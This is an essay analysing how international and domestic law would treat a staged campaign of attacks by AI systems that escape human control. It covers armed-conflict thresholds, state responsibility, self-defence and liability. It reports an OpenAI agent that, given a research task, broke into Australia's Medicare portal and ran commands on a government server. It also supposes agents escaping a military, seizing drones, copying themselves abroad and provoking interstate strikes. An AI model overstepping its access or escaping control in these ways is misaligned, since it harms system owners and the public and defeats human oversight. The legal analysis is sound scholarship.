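Stage 2 is probably not an armed conflict either. The disruption lasts about as long as the fighting in Argentina, but there organised militants and soldiers shot at one another. At Stage 2 the state's main response might be to restart generators and move patients. The Boškoski judges looked for a sustained campaign in which both sides took part in hostilities, and a single day of attacks with none afterwards doesn't fit that description. A very high death toll would make Stage 2 harder to classify, because the Haradinaj judges gave more weight to intensity than to duration.

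The violence at Stage 3 could easily be intense enough for an armed conflict. The government would almost certainly deploy troops, and if the attacks spread across the country, thousands of people fled and the army fought the drones for months, the situation would be similar to Macedonia's in 2001 or worse.

Organisation would then be the main issue. A ceasefire might provide the best evidence. If one system announced that the attacks would stop at noon and they stopped everywhere, it would be difficult to deny that something was in command. If half of the attacks continued, the "group" might be several groups or none. Investigators already struggle with this problem with human groups. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence* describes how hard it can be to tell where one armed group ends and another begins. The problem is worse with software because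 agents can copy themselves, and copies with different instructions might no longer pursue the same goal.

Even with proof of coordination, lawyers would disagree about whether machines can be a party to an armed conflict. On the functional view, Stage 3 would be a non-international armed conflict. On the other views, criminal and emergency law would apply despite the extreme violence, although the government could still use soldiers.

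At Stage 4, the human supporters make an armed conflict much easier to establish. If they had leaders, carried out attacks and could enforce rules among themselves, they could themselves qualify as an armed group, with the AI systems as their weapons. Their own part in the violence would still have to be substantial, so only paying for servers or posting messages of support would not make them an armed group.

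The case is harder if the supporters take orders from an AI system. The people could be punished individually, but the "responsible command" would be a machine. The Tadić line of cases does not resolve this. One could argue that human cell leaders provide enough control or, on the other side, that a group cannot apply the law if its real commander cannot bear legal duties.

The systems' presence in a second country would not by itself make the conflict international. The two states would normally have to be fighting each other, or the second state would have to control the group closely enough for the group's acts to count as the state's own.

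### The drug cartel precedent

Governments sometimes say they are in an armed conflict even when it isn't clear that one exists. On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, and President Trump said the strike had killed 11 people. More strikes followed. In a notice to Congress that became public a month after the first strike, his administration said that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels and called the suspected smugglers "unlawful combatants". On that basis, the government claimed the power to kill people whom the coast guard would ordinarily have arrested.

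Many lawyers rejected the claim. The people on the boats were not attacking American forces. The administration relied on the deaths that drugs cause in the United States, but selling a dangerous product is not armed violence, even if it kills many of the people who buy it. Critics also doubted that the cartels, which often work through loose and changing networks, were organised armed groups. In October 2025 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes violated international human rights law and called on the United States to stop them.

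The criticism is especially convincing on intensity. A government's own strikes count when measuring the intensity of the violence, but they can't create an armed conflict with a group that isn't fighting back. Otherwise, a state could give itself the powers of war simply by using them.

The episode shows how little might prevent a similar claim about AI systems. It carries little legal weight, because one government's contested assertion does not change the Tadić test. But an administration that could describe smuggling as an armed conflict would find it easier to do so at Stage 3, when there would be real attacks and casualties. The main legal weakness of the claim would then be that the attackers had no human members, whereas critics of the cartel claim said that the cartels, which did have human members, were not engaged in hostilities with the United States.

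## Whose act would it be in law?

International law cannot hold an AI system responsible, so a country under attack would have to look for a responsible person or government. If a state's own armed forces ran the systems, that state would probably have to answer for what they did, even if the systems had ignored every order. If the systems came from a private company, or from a model that anyone can download, usually no state would be responsible for the attacks. But a government that knew systems on its territory were harming another country might be responsible for failing to act.

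### The rules on state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). States never turned these Articles into a treaty, but lawyers generally treat them as customary law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, has relied on them.

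Under Article 2, a state is responsible when the law attributes conduct to it and that conduct breaks one of its international obligations. Legal attribution differs from what investigators mean by the word, because they may prove which server an attack came from, and even which model was running on it, without showing that any state was behind it. A responsible state must stop the conduct and make good the damage. The injured state may take countermeasures that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement. These must not involve force.

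A state can be responsible for something that nobody in its government wanted, unless the rule in question requires intent, as the ban on genocide does. But a state can act only through people, as the ICJ's predecessor observed in 1923. Lawyers therefore need some human act or omission to attribute to the state, such as an officer's decision to deploy a system or a ministry's failure to secure it.

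Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, from the head of government to a village mayor. Article 5 adds private bodies that exercise public powers, but only while they are exercising them. If the law gives a railway company its own police, the state is responsible for the arrests they make but not for the company's ticket sales.

Article 7 deals with officials who exceed their authority. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, then took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission later held Mexico responsible, whether or not the officers' superiors had forbidden their actions, because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means that came with it.

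Article 8 attributes the conduct of private people and groups to a state only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ interpreted control strictly in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support and for a few operations in which it took part, but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

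The appeals judges in the *Tadić* case later preferred a looser test, "overall control", which a state meets if it funds a group and helps to plan and supervise the group's military operations. The International Law Commission points out that those judges were deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. So at Stage 4 the second country's control over the human supporters might be enough to make the conflict international without making that country responsible for every attack.

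A government can also become responsible for an act after it has begun. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Two weeks later Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah. The court treated the occupation as Iran's act from then on. Article 11 contains the same rule. A government probably would not become responsible under it just by praising the AI systems in its data centres, but it might if it protected them and used their attacks to bargain.

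Article 10 covers rebel movements. A state is not responsible for the acts of a movement it defeats, but if the movement becomes the government, the state is responsible for what the movement did on the way to power. If the human supporters at Stage 4 took over the country, its new government could owe compensation for the campaign. It is unclear whether that would include attacks by AI systems that the supporters never commanded, because the rule is based on the assumption that the organisation that fought is the one that now governs.

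### A military system that escapes

Suppose an air force is testing AI agents that plan drone raids. The agents escape its control, seize some of its drones and bomb an airfield in a neighbouring country.

Lawyers could argue in two ways that the air force's government is responsible. They could treat the agents like the officers in the Caire case, who disobeyed orders while using what the army had given them. They could also treat the agents as equipment and attribute to the government the human decisions around them, such as testing armed agents without a reliable way to stop them. The second argument fits existing law better, because an AI system has no official capacity to act in. But it is less certain to succeed, since the lawyers might have to show that the test or the poor safeguards broke some obligation. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

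The government might plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply, as when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. But a state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a government that had armed the agents itself would probably have done one or the other.

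Once the raid counts as the act of a state, the fighting could become an international armed conflict, even though neither government chose it, because the threshold between states is so low. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention offers a respectable argument against this result. It excludes from international armed conflict any mistakes and unauthorised acts that the state does not endorse, even if the state is responsible for them. On that view, the air force's government could prevent a conflict by disowning the raid at once and helping to stop the drones.

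India and Pakistan came close to this situation in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Nobody died. India blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret, Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three air force officers. That accident was over once the missile landed, but if AI agents kept bombing after their government apologised, the apology would be much harder to believe.

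If the neighbour didn't believe it and bombed the air base, one state would be deliberately using force against another, and an international armed conflict would exist even on the ICRC's view. Whether the neighbour could claim self-defence against an attack that no human intended is a separate question.

### A company's model, or anyone's

A state is normally not responsible for what a private company's AI model does. It does not become responsible merely because the company is headquartered there, pays taxes there or holds a government licence. Even state ownership is not enough by itself. The state would be responsible only if the company was exercising public powers, for example by running border checks, or if the government had instructed or controlled the conduct in question.

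Loss of control makes Article 8 particularly hard to satisfy. Suppose an intelligence service hires a company to map a rival's power grid, and the company's AI agents shut the grid down. In general, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully, and it is not responsible for conduct that has escaped its direction. The government could therefore argue that it ordered only the mapping. The rival could reply that anyone who gives an AI agent a broad goal and access to a power grid has accepted whatever means the agent finds. That argument seems fair, but no court has adopted it.

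A state is legally responsible for what a soldier does when he exceeds his orders, but often not for what a contractor does in the same situation. A government that expected trouble would therefore have a reason to leave its riskiest AI agents with a contractor.

A model that anyone can download has an even weaker link to any state. The developer cannot recall it, users can strip out its safeguards, and copies may be running in dozens of countries. Allowing the release does not mean a government directed what every later copy would do. Yang (2025) points out in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* that existing law has no mechanism for sharing responsibility when one state's algorithms run on another's hardware, and warns that open-source tools can hide a state's use of proxies. A state that secretly gave the orders would still be responsible under Article 8, but the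 victim would have to prove that it gave them.

### What a state must do about systems on its territory

If an attack can't be attributed to any state, the injured country may still have a complaint against the state where the systems are running. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and did not warn approaching ships. The case is a useful precedent for harm caused by an unknown party or by software, which can't itself be held responsible.

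A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the effort this requires "due diligence". The state must take the measures reasonably available to it once it knows of the harm or, many lawyers would add, once it should have known. At Stage 4, the second country's government might have to warn the country under attack, preserve the records and order hosting companies to disconnect servers.

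The duty is only to try, so a government would not necessarily have broken it if officials shut down one data centre after the agents had already copied themselves to another. A poor country with few engineers would have to do less than a rich one. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent something only if that thing happens, so a government that was careless but lucky would not have breached it. If the systems were running in 20 countries, each government would have this duty for the servers on its territory, though none could end the campaign alone.

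Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts said that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since described due diligence online as a legal obligation. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to support a binding rule. One reason for caution is that much of the world's internet traffic passes through servers in a few countries, which would have to do the most to comply. In the *Tallinn Manual*, most of the experts accepted the duty but did not think it obliged governments to monitor networks.

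The UN norm also has a gap that matters for AI, because it covers only "internationally wrongful acts", which are by definition acts of a state. If AI agents attack a country on nobody's orders, there may be no such act, and on a literal reading the norm would not apply to the state where they are running. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids this problem because its test is whether an operation affects another state's rights and has serious consequences for it. That wording could cover AI agents, at least by analogy.

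The country where the campaign takes place may also be liable to foreign investors. *The Secret History of Successful Rebellions in the Law of State Responsibility*, published by the European Society of International Law, describes an arbitration in which Egypt was liable because it had not taken enough care to protect a foreign-owned pipeline from terrorists. An earlier tribunal had accepted the same principle for damage by rebels. A foreign company whose power station burned down at Stage 3 could try a similar claim under an investment treaty, without having to show whose act the fire was.

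### The Medicare breach, rule by rule

The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a minor but real test of these rules. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and research on medical spending is not an exercise of public power, so Articles 4 and 5 don't apply. Article 8 doesn't either, unless evidence emerges that the US government gave instructions. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. There is also no sign that the US government has adopted the intrusion as its own.

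The duty of due diligence would not help Australia much. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, long after the agent had finished, and a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. The United States also denies that the duty is binding online. Even if Australia could attribute the breach to the United States, it would still have to show that reading some program files on a foreign server broke an international obligation, and states disagree about whether it does. On the known facts, therefore, no state was responsible.

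Alpert argues that AI agents can commit a hostile act without any human deciding to. If a Russian or Chinese entity had done the same thing, he writes, Australia would rightly have assumed it was a deliberate political choice. He thinks that assumption is no longer safe for anyone, friend or adversary. Australia had weeks to investigate, but leaders in a worse crisis might have only minutes and could mistake an accident for an attack.

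This is persuasive as a warning about politics, but "hostile acts without intent" are less new in law than the phrase suggests, because state responsibility has seldom depended on intent. The Medicare case lacked a link to a state, and it would also have lacked one if an OpenAI employee had broken in by hand on their own initiative. The same rules would apply to a Chinese company. Australia might suspect Beijing sooner than it would suspect Washington, but it would still need evidence of state instructions or control.

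### Does machine autonomy break attribution?

Scholars disagree about how much difference autonomy makes. In *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, Antunes finds two kinds of autonomy in the ICJ's reasoning about the contras. Operational autonomy is having the means to act, such as weapons, information and training. Functional autonomy is the freedom to decide how to use them, and a group is linked to a state when it lacks this freedom. Antunes argues that AI has operational autonomy but no functional autonomy, because its developers' choices fix what it can do.

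That ought to make attribution easier, but Antunes thinks it identifies the wrong party, because the people who limit the machine are mostly private developers. To hold the state responsible, a claimant would have to connect it to the developers and the developers to the machine's behaviour, and he doubts that anyone could do both. A commander could also say that he had only deployed the system and had no control over its choices. Antunes accepts that these difficulties would not arise if a state formally made AI systems part of its armed forces.

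His description of AI fits current agents poorly. He wrote in 2023 about systems built for one task that cannot act outside it. The Medicare agent was given a research task and found a way to run commands on a government server. One could defend him by saying that its training produced that persistence. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". But if developers created that tendency without foreseeing its results, it is weak evidence that they decided the outcome.

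Yang is less inclined to blame the technology, and concludes that much of the legal difficulty with military AI consists of traditional questions. But Yang concedes that when an AI system escalates an attack by itself, it is hard to determine under current doctrine whether this is a deliberate act of state or a technical anomaly. For a state's own forces, that distinction may matter less than it seems, since states are already responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. Governments have also shown little wish to shift responsibility to machines. In 2019 a UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

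Yang's view seems stronger at both ends of the range. An army remains responsible for its systems however independently they act, and a private firm's misconduct was never the state's, whether people or machines carried it out. Autonomy creates a real problem in between, when a government has given a private operator some instructions and the agents do something else.

### Prosecuting developers and operators

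Autonomy is a bigger problem in criminal law, where guilt usually depends on what a particular defendant intended or knew. After the Medicare breach, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in the same Information Age article, said a possible offence was unauthorised access to restricted data, but called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent can't have intent or knowledge in law, so the prosecutor would need to prove that whoever deployed it intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. In the Medicare case, that would mean proving that OpenAI intended the access and not just some research on medical spending.

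Australian law offers prosecutors one way round this. They can prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. That would be difficult for a first, unforeseen breach, but easier if managers had read about many earlier breaches and changed nothing.

Deaths might make a prosecution easier, because manslaughter by gross negligence in England and Australia requires no intention to harm anyone. If a company had ignored repeated warnings that its agents were attacking hospital systems and patients died at Stage 2, a prosecutor would have to show that the company fell badly short of reasonable care and that its carelessness caused the deaths. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering would follow similar reasoning but would not require a death.

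If the campaign became an armed conflict, prosecutors might consider war crimes charges, which generally require that the defendant at least knew what would follow or accepted the risk. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if he knowingly fails to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this doctrine to developers, procurement officers and operators. They would also convict, as accessories, people who knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful results more likely.

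The proposal covers targeting software that advises human officers. It would be hard to apply to a liberation campaign, because a commander is liable only for forces under his control, and these systems would by definition have escaped human control. It could still apply to an officer who saw a system start choosing forbidden targets and left it running until it escaped.

### Who would pay?

Civil claims are easier to bring than prosecutions because a claimant normally has to prove a case only on the balance of probabilities and doesn't need to show intent. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused foreseeable damage. The incidents of 2026 have made it much harder for developers to argue that a break-in by an AI agent was unforeseeable. Courts also consider how easily the defendant could have avoided the harm.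 As a precaution, Walsh suggested disconnecting the computer from the internet.

Causation would be harder to prove. A hospital that had ignored a known vulnerability might share the blame for deaths at Stage 2, and so might a customer who had switched off the agent's safeguards. At Stage 4 the developer could argue that the human supporters' deliberate acts broke the chain of causation between its mistake and the damage. People who lost only money in a blackout often can't recover it in negligence.

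Under product liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's revised directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets an injured person claim by showing that a defect caused damage. The directive might not help the victims of an internal model like the one in the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had never put on the market. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who released a model that way might therefore owe nothing under the directive, and whoever downloaded it might be impossible to find or unable to pay.

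Courts generally give foreign states immunity for military acts, so victims of an AI system that escaped from a foreign army would have to rely on their own government to demand compensation from that state.

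## When could a state use force against AI systems on another state's territory?

A country under attack from AI systems could lawfully bomb the computers they run on in another country if the other country's government agreed or the UN Security Council authorised it. Otherwise it would have to claim self-defence, and lawyers disagree about whether that claim is valid even when the attackers are human.

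If the second country's government had sent the systems in Stage 4, the victim could treat it like any other aggressor. The case is harder if the government did not send them, may not have known about them, and is responsible at most for failing to stop them.

### How serious an attack must be

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

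Some illegal force falls short of an armed attack. The International Court of Justice explained the difference in *Nicaragua*, its 1986 judgment in the case about the contras. The United States had argued that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, whose rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands over a border could qualify if its "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack if regular troops had done it. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support could not qualify, though it might still be illegal. By analogy, a government that knowingly let AI systems use its computing power might be breaking the law, but that alone would not be an armed attack.

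Governments generally apply the same test to cyber operations. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence*, an online guide for lawyers, an operation would undoubtedly qualify as an armed attack only if it seriously injured or killed a number of people, or significantly damaged property. The United States, unusually, holds that any illegal use of force justifies self-defence. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused substantial deaths or considerable physical or economic damage. The Netherlands noted the same year that states had not agreed on how to classify operations that do very serious harm without killing anyone or destroying anything.

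Months of drone attacks would be serious enough on any of these views. But the victim would also have to show that the attacks came at least partly from the second country. If the drones took off and received their orders in the victim's own country, and the foreign servers held only dormant copies of the software, it would be hard to call those servers the source of an armed attack.

### Does an armed attack need intent?

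The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua* suggests that intent matters. The judges knew so little about the circumstances or "possible motivations" of armed incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica that they found it difficult to decide whether the incursions were an armed attack.

The second passage comes from the *Oil Platforms* case (International Court of Justice, 2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and said it was responding to a series of Iranian attacks on shipping, including a mine explosion under a tanker, the *Bridgeton*. The court found that the evidence did not establish that Iran had laid the mine with "the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

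These passages probably don't rule out self-defence against a campaign that no human intended, although a strict reading would. In both cases the judges were deciding whether one state had attacked another. Iran and Iraq were at war and both were laying mines, so intention helped to show whether the United States was a target. For the mine that damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, the judges concentrated on whether Iran had laid it. They found the evidence, which included matching serial numbers on other mines, "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They did not exclude the possibility that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, even though a mine can't select its target.

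International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law is already moving away from intention and towards effects, causation and what a state could reasonably have foreseen. One reason is that the intention behind an autonomous system's behaviour may be impossible to establish. However, a test based only on effects would let a government treat any sufficiently deadly accident as an attack. If the missile that India fired by mistake in 2022 had hit a crowded market, Pakistan would have suffered the effects of an attack but would have had nothing left to defend against once India explained and apologised.

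Intent may therefore matter most in judging whether force is still necessary. If AI systems keep attacking a state for months, that state needs defending whether or not anyone intended the attacks to start. No court has ruled on this question.

### An attacker that is neither a state nor a group of people

Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be in an armed attack. The day after al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001, the Security Council passed a resolution about them that recognised the right of self-defence, and few governments objected when the United States invoked that right in Afghanistan. From 2014 the United States bombed Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Australia, Canada, Turkey and several European countries wrote to the Council to justify their own operations there.

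The journal article *Self-defence and non-state actors* offers a legal theory for this practice. It argues that an armed attack is a "factual occurrence", whoever commits it, so the right of self-defence covers attacks by groups operating from another state. On this view, violations of the host state's sovereignty are excused if they are incidental to the defence.

Other lawyers and many governments object that this rewrites the Charter. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice described Article 51 as concerning an armed attack by one state against another, although some judges criticised that reading. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the court left open whether a state could defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has opposed reinterpreting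 Article 51. France fought Islamic State in Syria but said in 2019 that it did not accept a general right of self-defence against groups whose acts no state is responsible for. It called Islamic State an exception because the group resembled a state.

Everyone in this debate has had groups of people in mind, so applying the argument to AI systems would extend it. Taken literally, a test that ignores who carried out the attack would cover software. The test would also need a limit, because a tsunami can kill more people than an army and nobody calls it an armed attack. AI systems that select targets, seize drones and adapt to a country's defences are much more like an army than a tsunami.

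The case for treating AI systems as attackers is stronger than the case for treating them as a party to an armed conflict, because a party must be able to bear duties under the laws of war, while an attacker arguably need not be bound by the rule against force. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* notes that this rule does not cover even human groups unless a state is responsible for their conduct. A government that accepts self-defence against al-Qaeda could therefore extend it to AI systems without much difficulty, but one that rejects it would have even more reason to do so for AI systems.

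The victim would have a more conventional claim if the human supporters at Stage 4 directed or carried out the attacks. If they only rented the servers, the victim would have to rely on the argument about machines.

### Asking the host government

The host government's consent is the safest legal basis for force. Australia's 2020 position, quoted by Cyber Law Toolkit, lists it as a legal basis alongside Security Council authorisation. Only the state can consent, so an invitation from the data centre's owner would not be enough. Consent that another state extracted by threats would be invalid. Consent covers only what the government agreed to, so Iraq's 2014 request for help against Islamic State gave the United States a legal basis for air strikes in Iraq but not in Syria.

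A cooperative host state would seldom need another state to bomb a data centre, because its own police could enter and disconnect the machines, perhaps with advice from foreign engineers. Force might be necessary if armed supporters of the AI systems had occupied the site or drones were guarding it. Even then, the host could ask for a raid that left the rest of the data centre working, because banks and hospitals might rely on it too.

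### When the host is "unwilling or unable"

Some governments claim the right to use force on a host state's territory without its consent if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with a threat there. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes this "unwilling or unable" doctrine as a controversial interpretation of self-defence. It requires an armed attack by a non-state group, launched from the host state's territory.

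In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no choice of means. Lawyers still quote his formula, but modern practice is divided. In 2008 Colombia bombed a camp of FARC guerrillas just inside Ecuador, and the Organization of American States called the raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty.

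Critics also object that the victim state usually decides for itself whether a host is unwilling or unable, in a hurry and on secret evidence. A poor country with few engineers might count as "unable" without having done anything wrong, and the victim state might be no more able to stop the AI systems itself.

Even governments that accept the doctrine agree that force must be necessary and proportionate. In *Oil Platforms* the court called the necessity requirement "strict and objective" and refused to leave it to the attacking state's discretion. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, and the court said this did not suggest that the Americans saw destroying them as necessary. A government planning to strike a data centre would likewise have a weak case for necessity if it had never told the host state about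 the building.

Necessity also depends on timing. In *Nicaragua* the court found that the American measures were not necessary, partly because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. Stage 2 lasts a single day, so by the time investigators had traced the systems abroad, a strike would look more like punishment than defence, unless there was good evidence that another attack was coming. At Stage 3 and after, the attacks are continuing, but if the systems have copied themselves to 20 countries, bombing one building may not stop anything, and a government can hardly call a strike necessary if it expects the strike to fail.

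The court's treatment of proportionality is also relevant to attacks of uncertain origin. The mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts* injured ten sailors but killed nobody. Four days later, the United States launched an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and two oil complexes. The court held that the operation was a disproportionate response to the mining of one ship "by an unidentified agency". A strike on one server hall during a deadly campaign might pass that test, but cutting off a whole region's electricity as a precaution probably would not.

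### The plea of necessity

International law also has a separate plea called necessity, which doesn't depend on who attacked. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and a state can't use the plea if it contributed to the danger. A government that had released the AI systems itself might fail that last condition.

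Unlike self-defence, the plea of necessity doesn't require an attacker, so in that respect it fits the liberation campaign better. The International Law Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the ship was abandoned on a reef in the open sea, whereas a data centre is in another state's territory and usually has people in it.

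Most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse force against another state. Article 26 rules out the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states can never set aside. In *Nicaragua* the court quoted the Commission's view that the Charter's ban on force is a conspicuous example of such a rule. Some scholars reply that only aggression is absolutely forbidden, so necessity might still excuse a small, limited use of force. That argument is risky because governments could use it to get round the limits on self-defence.

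Necessity is more useful for measures short of force. If engineers in the victim state could delete the systems remotely without harming anyone or damaging the building, doing so might still violate the host's sovereignty, but necessity could excuse it. Germany said in 2021 that a state might rely on necessity to justify online operations in some cases where it could not use countermeasures or self-defence. If remote deletion would work, the victim state would also find it hard to argue that bombing was necessary.

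### What the Security Council could do

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may act once it determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It does not have to find that there was an armed attack, or even an attacker. It can order measures without force under Article 41, which expressly include cutting communications, or authorise military action under Article 42. It could require every government to disconnect the systems, which might be more useful than permission to bomb one site.

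The Security Council can identify a threat to international peace and security even if no human is behind it. In Resolution 2177, adopted in September 2014, it determined that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although nobody had caused the epidemic deliberately. The Council was worried about the disease's effects on fragile countries, including the danger of civil unrest. The same reasoning would easily cover AI systems that shut down hospitals and power supplies in several countries.

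The precedent is limited because the resolution urged governments to send medical help and lift travel restrictions but did not authorise force. It also passed unanimously, because any country could support it without admitting fault. A resolution authorising states to bomb data centres would need nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the AI systems were running in one of those five countries, its government could veto the resolution.

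The UN Security Council's AI briefing on 23 September 2026 was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. That argument covers people misusing AI but not AI acting by itself.

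The invited speakers put more weight on loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none could contain alone (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said loss of control and misuse were serious enough for the Council to consider (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). He also proposed that states notify one another of AI incidents significant to global security. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for faster ways to report and classify incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

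Governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. China's ambassador wanted closer international cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls, as 尚 and 谭 reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) for Xinhua's Chinese service.

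No speaker is reported to have proposed that the Council declare loss of control a threat to the peace. But the members were arguing about regulation in calm conditions, and they might quickly agree to order the disconnection of systems that were killing people in all their countries. They would be much less likely to agree on military action in one member's territory.

### What allies would owe

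A state under attack may ask others to help defend it. In *Nicaragua*, the court held that the victim itself must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and must request help. El Salvador publicly declared this in August 1984, more than two years after the United States began the activities that the declaration was supposed to justify, and the court counted the delay as evidence against the American claim.

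Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one NATO member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member must then assist with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. The treaty does not specify who the attacker must be. Members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they did not confirm that it applied until they had concluded that the attacks were directed from abroad. On that precedent, Stage 3 would probably fall outside Article 5 because the campaign is confined to one country. Stage 4 might fall within it, if members agreed that machines can carry out an armed attack. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but it decides case by case.

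Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union obliges members to aid a member that is "the victim of armed aggression on its territory". France invoked it in 2015 after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, so EU governments have already accepted that the aggressor need not be a state. Aid under the clause must comply with Article 51 of the UN Charter, so the same disputes about self-defence apply.

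The solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, would be much easier to use. It covers terrorist attacks and any "natural or man-made disaster", and the EU's rules for applying it define a disaster by its severe impact on people, the environment or property. A member state could ask for generators, medical teams and soldiers as early as Stage 2 without deciding what the AI systems were. But the clause provides help inside the affected country and does not authorize strikes on servers abroad.

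### How a strike could start a war

The host government would probably regard an unauthorised strike on its territory as an armed attack by the state that launched it. If the strike was unlawful and serious enough, the host could defend itself under Article 51. The two states could then be in an international armed conflict even though both wanted the AI systems stopped.

States have done something similar against human militants on another state's territory. In January 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones at what it called militant bases in Pakistan. Two days later Pakistan struck what it called militant hideouts in Iran. Each government said it was targeting an armed group, not the other state. They calmed the crisis within days, partly because both could claim to have responded and neither wanted to continue.

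A strike on a data centre could be harder to contain. The building might also hold the host's government records or military systems, and its owner might be a company from a third country. The host may doubt that the AI systems were ever there, since a rival could make the same claim as an excuse to destroy its best computers. The hostile acts by AI systems that Alpert warns of in *US v China* would happen without a political decision, so a victim state that responded with military force would be the first of the two states to use force deliberately.

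The AI systems might provoke a strike, for example by routing an attack through a rival's military network. This is speculation, though human hackers already disguise where their attacks come from. RAND's players wanted rapid cooperation with China against a rogue AI agent, which would be difficult if American missiles had already hit a Chinese data centre.

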